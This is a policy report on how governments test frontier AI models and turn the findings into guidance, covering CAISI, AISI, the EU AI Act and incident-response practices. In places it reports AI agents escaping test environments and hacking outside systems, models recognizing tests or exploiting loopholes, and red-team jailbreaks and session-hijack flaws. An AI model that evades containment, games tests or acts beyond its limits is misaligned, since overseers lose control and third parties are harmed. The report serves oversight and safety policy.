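Internal documents can explain results that tests alone cannot. AISI, for example, lacks the training details it would need to check why Mythos 5 attacked real people in July. Documents can also show what a model does before launch. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, in which AISI warned that companies "are now using AI to build their next models". A model could do this work inside a company long before its launch, and a test at launch would come too late to prevent any harm it did there. Governments can see some of this stage. AISI has attacked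 companies' internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses, and the US center has tested unreleased models.

An evaluator with a model's weights could look inside the model for signs that it has recognized a test, and could run tests without the developer seeing the questions. Anyone can do both with an open-weight model. Developers of closed models have a good reason not to share the weights, since every copy is another target for thieves. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Evaluators could instead run their software on the developer's machines, but the developer might then be able to see the tests.

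### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that the center later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 a spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

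On 5 May 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow it to test models before and after release and to do research with the companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers "frequently" supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, though NIST gave no figure. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

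AISI has similar arrangements, including one with Microsoft that it announced the same day. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, but that agreement did not prevent the dispute of September 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The center's agreements were already in place when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, amid concern about models' hacking abilities. The order created a separate route for the government to examine new models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to design it, in consultation with other officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was not one of the three lead agencies.

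*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains how the process should work. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Companies often give selected partners a model well before the public, so the government would get access earlier than suggested by some news reports, which describe the period as 30 days before public release.

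An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an analysis by another law firm, Taft. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries that the order would make American companies less competitive. Thirty days is enough for many hacking tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through AISI's hardest range in about 15 hours. It would also cover the first two stages of the testing plan AISI described in 2024, which together take two to four weeks. It would be too short for the several weeks of expert work that AISI planned for a model with a large jump in ability, or for a trial like the eight-week biology study by Hong and colleagues.

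The order states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording gives officials no new power, but it leaves their existing powers, such as control over exports, in place.

California, New York and the EU all decide which models need extra scrutiny by how much computing power went into training them, as Latham & Watkins point out. A developer can work out that amount for itself, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can hack. A threshold based on benchmarks tests that ability more directly. But because this one is classified, a company may have to ask the government whether its model exceeds the threshold, and outsiders may never find out what the threshold is.

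### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the deadline, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials in Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was not clear that day whether the text was final. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review covers only closed models. It therefore gives the government no early look at American open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

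Forlini could not establish why the White House wanted secrecy. National security is one possible reason, because companies could train their models to pass tests they had seen, and a list of the abilities that worry the government most might help an enemy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

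McGuire has the better argument, at least about the rules. Officials could keep the test questions and the exact threshold classified and still publish how long a review lasts, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether the government is treating companies equally or whether anyone has skipped the process.

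### How voluntary is voluntary?

The administration was influencing releases before the framework existed. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both until it had worked with the government on their security. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

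OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July.

Later reports suggested that the arrangement was becoming routine. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a program that gives selected organizations early access to models with strong hacking skills. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which cites CNBC, both companies needed government approval for their lists of partners. But an official said in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

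Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense. No licensing law requires OpenAI to accept the government's list, but it has a strong reason to agree because it has just seen export controls push a rival's best models off the market. The result resembles compulsory review without published criteria.

### Seventeen days in the autumn

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access, though similar American organizations did get access. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI reportedly had no early access to those models either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI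 models* (Kelly, 2026), written three days later.

The news site Politico reported on 24 September that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

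A senior American official gave two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The first reason is serious, because if a model can find unknown flaws in software that American hospitals and power stations use, their defenders benefit from a head start. But it better supports giving the US the model first than denying AISI access until the US has finished. AISI's job is to find such dangers, and the two institutes had tested models together before. The official also said this had been US policy with every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of early access to Anthropic's models.

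On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to Butcher, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) in The Straits Times.

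AISI's later work supports the report. By 23 October AISI had published results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, two of the models it had missed. In November it reported on GPT-6.2 Astra with the hacking safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models it was closer to six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. AISI had paused its most dangerous hacking tests for most of September anyway, so it lost less testing than those dates suggest. But it did lose the chance to warn the developers about problems in four models before they were released.

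### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers that neither AISI nor CAISI has. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

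Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access through the API that customers use or by deeper technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

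The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI by early December 2026. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

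Those cases would raise the question of whether the Act covers such tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Lawmakers included it for a sensible reason, so that researchers would not need approval for every experiment.

The Act's text also gives the Commission some support. The same article says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's computers is no longer confined to a laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to deal with dangers that may stem from a model's development as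 well as from its sale or use. That argument would help most where the model, or an earlier version of it, is already on sale in the EU, and least against a company that kept a model entirely for its own use.

The dispute affects more than these two companies. If the exemption is broad, the Commission can compel access to models that customers already have, but it must rely on developers' goodwill to examine models still in development. AISI and CAISI do some of their most useful work at that stage.

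### Will Britain legislate?

British ministers have been promising AI legislation for more than two years. In July 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill*. In a parliamentary debate in January 2026, one speaker complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled, according to Westminster Brief.

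Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. Narayan said the government would regulate to deal with "material risks" to jobs and national security, according to Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham's biggest priorities* (2026). Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that by October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

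The most concrete plan that month was a set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Butcher, they would set stricter requirements for companies that run critical national infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. The government would learn more about attacks from these reports, but a report from a power company, for example, can't replace access to the model used in an attack.

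On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a call for international action, and Burnham has promised to pursue common safety standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In Britain, as of mid-November, AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation.

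### Should access be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its results. Before the Commission could enforce anything, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and AISI had received models without safeguards. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but much of what testers need is harder to compel, such as engineers' advice on how to get the best results from it. A company that resented the demand could do the minimum and have its lawyers contest the rest.

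Britain faces the further difficulty that the obstacle in September was the American government, which a British law could not have overruled. Such a law would have forced Anthropic and OpenAI to defy one government or the other, and they might have responded by launching later in Britain. AISI regained its access through diplomacy.

One argument for making companies take part is that a careless developer has the most to hide and can decline if testing is voluntary. Voluntary testing can also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because one that waits a month for the results may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. It could also give governments access to training records and to models that companies use only internally, which companies have less reason to share than a product they want a government to approve of.

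Dependence on developers' goodwill might also affect what testers publish, because an institute that wants access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. AISI's blunt reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that it has resisted this pressure, but outsiders can't judge the findings it has kept private.

Legal powers need not end cooperation. Banks routinely help their supervisors, partly because they know the supervisors could compel them. The AI Act similarly lets officials start with a discussion before they demand access to a model. If companies become less helpful to the Commission than to AISI over the next few years, that would be good evidence for relying on voluntary access.

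For now, it seems better to use voluntary agreements for routine testing and give governments a legal right to test when a company refuses. Britain could make that right a condition of selling a model there, as the EU does, but it would also need to cover models still in development to match the access AISI gets by agreement. In the United States, Congress would have to create the right. Published rules would also limit what officials can do, and American companies have some reason to want such limits after a summer in which the government could hold back their products without a licensing law.

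## How do findings become guidance for developers?

When an institute finds a weakness in a model, it tells the developer privately, and the developer can often fix it before release. If the same kind of problem keeps turning up, a government may also publish advice for the whole industry, which takes longer. Developers have fixed problems after private reports, in at least one case within a day. It is less clear whether they follow published advice, except where a law gives them a reason to.

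### From a test result to a repair

After receiving a report, a developer may change how it detects and bans abusive accounts, retrain the model, or adjust the filters around it. The testers can then attack the new version to see whether the fix works.

In one of the best-documented cases, from 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user, and found two new security flaws. The flaws looked harmless at first because of OpenAI's other defenses, but CAISI's staff turned them into an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an outsider take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

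AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. Some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in filters or company rules. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025, that AISI had found several ways past the model's own refusals. One also got past every other layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when the card came out.

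Anthropic also gave both institutes access to its safeguards. After they found a universal jailbreak, the company redesigned part of its safeguards, because blocking only that jailbreak would not have fixed the underlying weakness. AISI describes its work with both companies as voluntary and ongoing.

These cases show that the process can work, but not how often. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British technology department's accounts for 2025–26, write that AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" in tests before release. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were, how many the developers fixed and how many remain undiscovered.

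Two teams that test the same system separately could estimate the last of these. If one team finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the total is roughly:

N ≈ a × b ÷ c

Suppose AISI found 12 weaknesses and CAISI found 10, with 4 in common. The estimated total would be 30 (12 × 10 ÷ 4). Together the teams would have found 18, leaving about 12 undiscovered. The real number would probably be higher, since the method assumes every weakness is equally easy to find. The two institutes have tested some of the same systems, so outsiders would learn more from a published overlap than from a count of reports.

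Passing a retest is also weaker evidence of a fix for an AI model than for ordinary software. A software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, which an engineer can replace. A jailbreak exploits something the model has learned, and a reworded version may still work after the developer has blocked the original. Testers therefore need to try variations on the original attack as well as repeating it. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC examined how far the software industry's methods of reporting flaws could help with jailbreaks.

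Developers still decide whether to release a model. The UK government says AISI's findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", which accurately describes a limited role. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 with one known bypass still open. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and lost their account. That may well be true of a careless attacker, but outsiders could not check it.

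### A draft on measuring uplift

A private report helps only one company, so the US center passes the lessons on to others by drafting recommended practices and publishing them for comment. Its newest draft, SP 2400-801, is about uplift. The center released it on 24 November 2026 and invited comments in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Researchers have measured uplift in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. AISI found a large benefit when beginners wrote laboratory instructions, while Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit when beginners did the work. A company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards could therefore pick whichever kind of study gives the more convenient answer.

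That choice can be expensive for a developer. Many companies have promised extra protections once a model passes a certain level of danger, and a common threshold is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Good guidance would have to cover sample size, who takes part, what the comparison group may use and which results count. Sample size is a serious obstacle. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a study needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That is about five times the size of their trial. Few developers would run a study that large before every release, so the guidance will be most useful if it helps them get reliable answers from shorter or simpler studies.

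SP 2400-801 is an initial public draft, so its recommendations could change and nobody has to follow them. The 90-day comment period closes on 22 February 2027.

On 30 January 2026 the center published an earlier draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, and took comments for 60 days. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft drew on the center's experience testing frontier models with American companies. The draft covers choosing what to test, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. The center asked readers which practices were missing or wrong, and which were already established. It didn't plan to publish the replies, so outsiders may never learn which changes the companies asked for.

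Even a final NIST guideline is not a formal standard, which usually comes from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Voluntary guidance from Britain has led to one in a neighboring field, the cybersecurity of AI. Britain published a code of practice in January 2025, and that April the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on it. Standards also need agreed terms. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a draft that defines types of attack on AI agents, partly so that later standards can use the same vocabulary.

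### Earlier guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework dates from January 2023, before either institute existed. It is very general because it is meant for any organization that builds or uses AI. Chen (2026), in *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call*, lists its four functions as govern, map, measure and manage, which mean deciding who is responsible for risks, identifying them, measuring them and acting on them. The framework is still in use, although in July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. It does not specify how much hacking ability is too much, so developers who follow it still have to find that limit elsewhere.

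In October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which lists nine things frontier developers could do. These include testing models, protecting the weights from theft, looking for misuse and checking training data for dangerous material. Under the most demanding process, a company would decide in advance what level of risk triggers extra protections, and be ready to pause if those protections aren't in place. It would also tell the authorities when a model reaches such a level, and again before release.

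The UK government called this guidance a "potential menu" and said it would need regular updating. It is now out of date as a description of good practice because it predates most of what institutes have learned about testing agents. Its advice on risk levels has lasted better, because companies later promised to follow a very similar approach.

In July 2024 the US institute published NIST AI 800-1, its first draft of guidance on misuse. It asked developers to predict how people might misuse a model, test for those dangers, guard against theft, hold back a release until they had the risk under control, and watch for misuse afterward. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in its comment, CDT (2024), that the draft left out bias, discrimination and hallucination. The group also wanted developers to consult people other than technical experts, such as social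 scientists.

The institute issued a second draft in January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office, and the draft appears to have gone no further. The center's mandate now focuses on hacking, biology and chemistry, so the broader guidance CDT wanted looks unlikely. Critics can respond during a comment period, but a change of government can affect the guidance more than their comments do.

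### Risks during development

Early advice to developers dealt mainly with a model's release. In its October 2026 paper on best practice, AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several risk management methods, because dangers now appear while a company is still developing a model. An agent under test may have tools, internet access and weaker safeguards than the released version. Companies also use unreleased models in their own research.

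The 2023 British document already warned that a dangerous model could do harm inside a company, or if someone stole it. Since then, agents have broken out of tests at several organizations, including AISI. AISI wants to work with companies on methods that could later become formal standards, but it isn't asking for the power to impose them.

Four days later, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a detailed list of such methods, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several address problems that occurred in AISI's July test.

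| Problem in AISI's test | Recommended practice |
|---|---|
| Agents had open access to the internet | Allow only approved connections where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| Nobody told agents what was off limits | State the scope of the task and any restrictions |
| Agents reused files and accounts that earlier agents had left | Use fresh infrastructure for each run and limit communication between agents |
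| No real-time monitoring designed for the test | Watch for unexpected activity and have a way to stop agents quickly |

Some of the other advice goes further. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes, and should pay special attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights. They should also rehearse their incident response and give outsiders a way to report incidents. After an incident, they should notify the government, share information publicly, and strengthen their controls before restarting the agents.

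NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. An event doesn't count if an outsider tricked the agent. The agencies have a separate term for near misses. With shared definitions, a government could compare incidents across companies, although the agencies still have to work out how to score severity.

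This guidance appeared less than three months after AISI's incident, which is quick for a government. The usual process is slower. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), came out in November. The next steps listed in the report include updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks.

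### What the institutes agreed in Seoul

Developers get test results from several governments and private firms, which may use different methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tried to reduce those differences in its first guidance document, completed in July 2026. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

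AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) offers guidance for outside evaluators. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and covers four subjects: choosing a goal and a suitable benchmark, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping proper logs and fixing faults. The institutes had learned the value of logging and fixing faults in their own joint tests, where a wrong file name in the instructions caused several failures.

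Members also published their own views on questions the document leaves open. Singapore's institute wants evaluators to test whole products in realistic conditions, since a model may behave differently inside a larger system. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision a test will inform, and what result would change it. Canada's favors publishing as much as possible about how a test works, except for material that would help an attacker or let developers train on the answers.

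Canada's exception is reasonable, but if evaluators keep their most sensitive questions secret, developers have to trust that the evaluators followed the methods in the shared guidance. The network plans to write more guidance, especially on agents.

### Do developers follow advice that nobody enforces?

Many companies now have written safety policies of the kind Britain asked for in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy METR studied in its first comparison, in August 2024, set levels of model ability that would trigger further action.

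Anthropic had published its policy a month before the British document, and the government openly based its list partly on what some companies were already doing, so not all of this came from the document. Governments collected ideas from the most careful companies and then pressed the others to adopt them. That is useful, but it is different from changing what the most careful companies do.

The other eight companies hadn't published a policy ten months after the deadline they had accepted. One was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which later released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The promise therefore had the least effect on some of the developers whose models are hardest to control after release.

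A published policy doesn't guarantee that a company acts on it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until August, although Britain had recommended that companies report on new models. Outsiders could see this delay, but they usually can't tell whether a company has followed advice about its internal tests or security.

Laws are starting to change these incentives. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they take account of national and international standards and accepted good practice. A company can still reject a NIST recommendation, but it must explain its approach publicly and can be fined for misleading statements. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements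 the law will matter well beyond the state.

Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, refers to NIST more directly. It can protect a company from liability if the company has substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI. This gives companies a practical reason to read guidance they could otherwise ignore.

The newer laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by the think tank IAPS, finds that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards and the dangers that remain. IAPS has written a single template for all three so that a company doesn't need to prepare separate reports.

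The EU code is voluntary advice that works alongside a binding law, the AI Act. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, so it avoids less by refusing to sign than it would by ignoring a purely voluntary guideline.

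Britain has no equivalent. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's approach, including a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on models in training or internal use, and compulsory incident reporting. The US federal government has also relied on promises. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

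Some developers want more than advice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements, citing the company's own failure to contain the agents that hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI isn't neutral, because its proposals would also bind its competitors and the firms that host other companies' models. But it already had controls meant to isolate those agents, so advice to install controls would have made little difference without someone checking that they worked.

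Before passing new laws, governments could start checking whether developers follow the guidance. They could ask each developer which of the ten American practices it follows and publish the answers. AISI already tests some companies' internal monitors by agreement, and could compare its findings with what those companies have said. That would give better evidence of uptake than counting published policies, though a company with something to hide could still decline to take part.

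## How do findings reach policymakers and the public?

Ministers and officials usually hear about dangerous findings privately, well before the public does, and some findings never become public. Evidence about AI changed government policy or advice at least twice in 2026, once on hacking and once on encryption. In both cases, AI companies supplied much of the evidence that prompted officials to act, and government testers played a smaller or less visible part.

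### What each channel is good for

A confidential briefing is fast and can include details that would help an attacker if published. AISI briefed the NCSC about its July incident on the day it stopped the agents, and told the public a week later. Briefings also suit findings about unreleased models, because they protect the developer's secrets. But the officials who receive a briefing may have no outside expert to check it with, and nobody else can tell whether they acted on it.

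Cyber agencies can turn a secret finding into public advice. The NCSC can tell companies to replace a system without explaining how it learned of the danger. The advice works only if people trust the agency, since they can't see the evidence.

Public reports are slower, but other researchers can challenge them, and governments without a testing institute can use them. Legislatures can also make officials answer questions on the record, though lawmakers can ask good questions only if they know the work exists. For example, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the American center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, said it needs close to $100 million a year.

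International scientific assessments are the slowest channel. They compile evidence from many countries and aim to summarize what experts agree on, which helps governments without their own specialists.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the best-known of these assessments. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). AISI provides the secretariat.

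The writers review existing research and run no tests themselves. Much of that research has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves faster than journals do. The first edition, in January 2025, dealt with this by listing signs of a good source, such as clearly described methods, an honest account of limitations and a fair discussion of objections. That leaves a lot to the writers' judgment, although the advisory panel and outside reviewers can object to a draft.

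Where experts disagree, the writers describe the range of opinion instead of forcing a consensus. The first edition recorded that some experts found it implausible that humans could lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. This shows ministers that the question is open, but it doesn't tell them how many experts hold each view.

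The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Its press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026) says that AI models had improved rapidly, especially at mathematics, coding and working without supervision. The report concluded that safety practices had not kept up, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. It also warned that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often recognized tests or exploited loopholes in them. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. Leaving them out probably makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to accept the same evidence.

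An annual report goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team published two short updates between editions, one in October 2025 and one in November, covering what models could do and safeguards. Even so, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after the second edition appeared, and that edition's account of hacking was soon outdated. A government that wants to know about a particular new model needs a testing institute. The report is more useful for judging whether the institute's results fit with other research.

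### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favor.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
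|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | Over 100 experts | 40 members serving three-year terms |
| Role of governments | Nominate an advisory panel | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects on society |
| Output in 2026 | Second edition, February | Preliminary report, July |

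Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, says the UN panel's members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel is due to publish a full report in 2027 and one every year.

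The preliminary report warns that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma, summarized in beSpacific's *UN*, in which governments need scientific evidence to make good rules but may miss the chance to act if they wait for it to become conclusive. The dilemma is real, but describing it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough, so people who want rules now and people who want to wait could both quote it.

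United Nations (2026) calls the preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although Bengio's group had already published two editions of its report. The word "global" fits the UN report better, since nearly every country could vote on the panel. But the UN report's conclusion about safeguards is less independent of the earlier group's work than it seems, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and both groups draw on much of the same published research.

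Neither group can cite a test that a government keeps secret, so if institutes publish less, both assessments will have to rely more on what companies choose to disclose.

### Did tests of Mythos Preview lead to the June order?

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This was a quick change of direction for an administration that had dismissed AI safety rules as a burden.

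Anthropic said in April that its model Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, and it gave access only to selected organizations so that they could look for flaws in their own software. AISI's published tests then confirmed a large jump in ability. At the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies, security firms and trade groups to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, including Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan to have the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

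Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives much of the credit for the order to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He warned about Mythos early, worked with the White House chief of staff to repair relations with Anthropic, and helped finish the order.

AISI's contribution is harder to trace. Its tests gave officials a reason to believe Anthropic's claims about the model, despite the company's interest in making its product look impressive, and showed how the model compared with rivals on the same tasks. But the public record doesn't show whether the people drafting the order relied on AISI's scores, CAISI's unpublished work or neither. Anthropic's decision to hold back a model it could have sold may well have persuaded them more than any score did.

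If Anthropic had kept quiet, AISI might still have raised the alarm, since it regularly tested the company's models before release. No one knows whether a private British warning would have had the same effect in Washington.

The order does suggest that officials wanted their own evidence, because it tells agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability. But it gives the job to agencies other than CAISI. Some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. The Journal described the order as a win for Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Evidence about Mythos explains why the White House acted in June, but not why it passed over CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing models.

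The next major decision came before the new tests could have been ready. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later in June, it was apparently acting on a tip from another company. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the tip concerned a loophole in the models' limits on finding software flaws. A competitor's warning can be accurate, but a government should check it before taking a product off the market. Officials and Anthropic held technical discussions about the problem only after the order.

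### Four days of advice on encryption

The second case moved faster. Much of the encryption that protects payments and messages depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can store encrypted data now and read it once such a computer exists. Governments are therefore asking organizations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. NIST published its main standards for these methods in 2024.

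On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published research by one of its internal models that included a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new methods. Organizations partway through an expensive switch to these methods now had reason to wonder whether the methods were safe.

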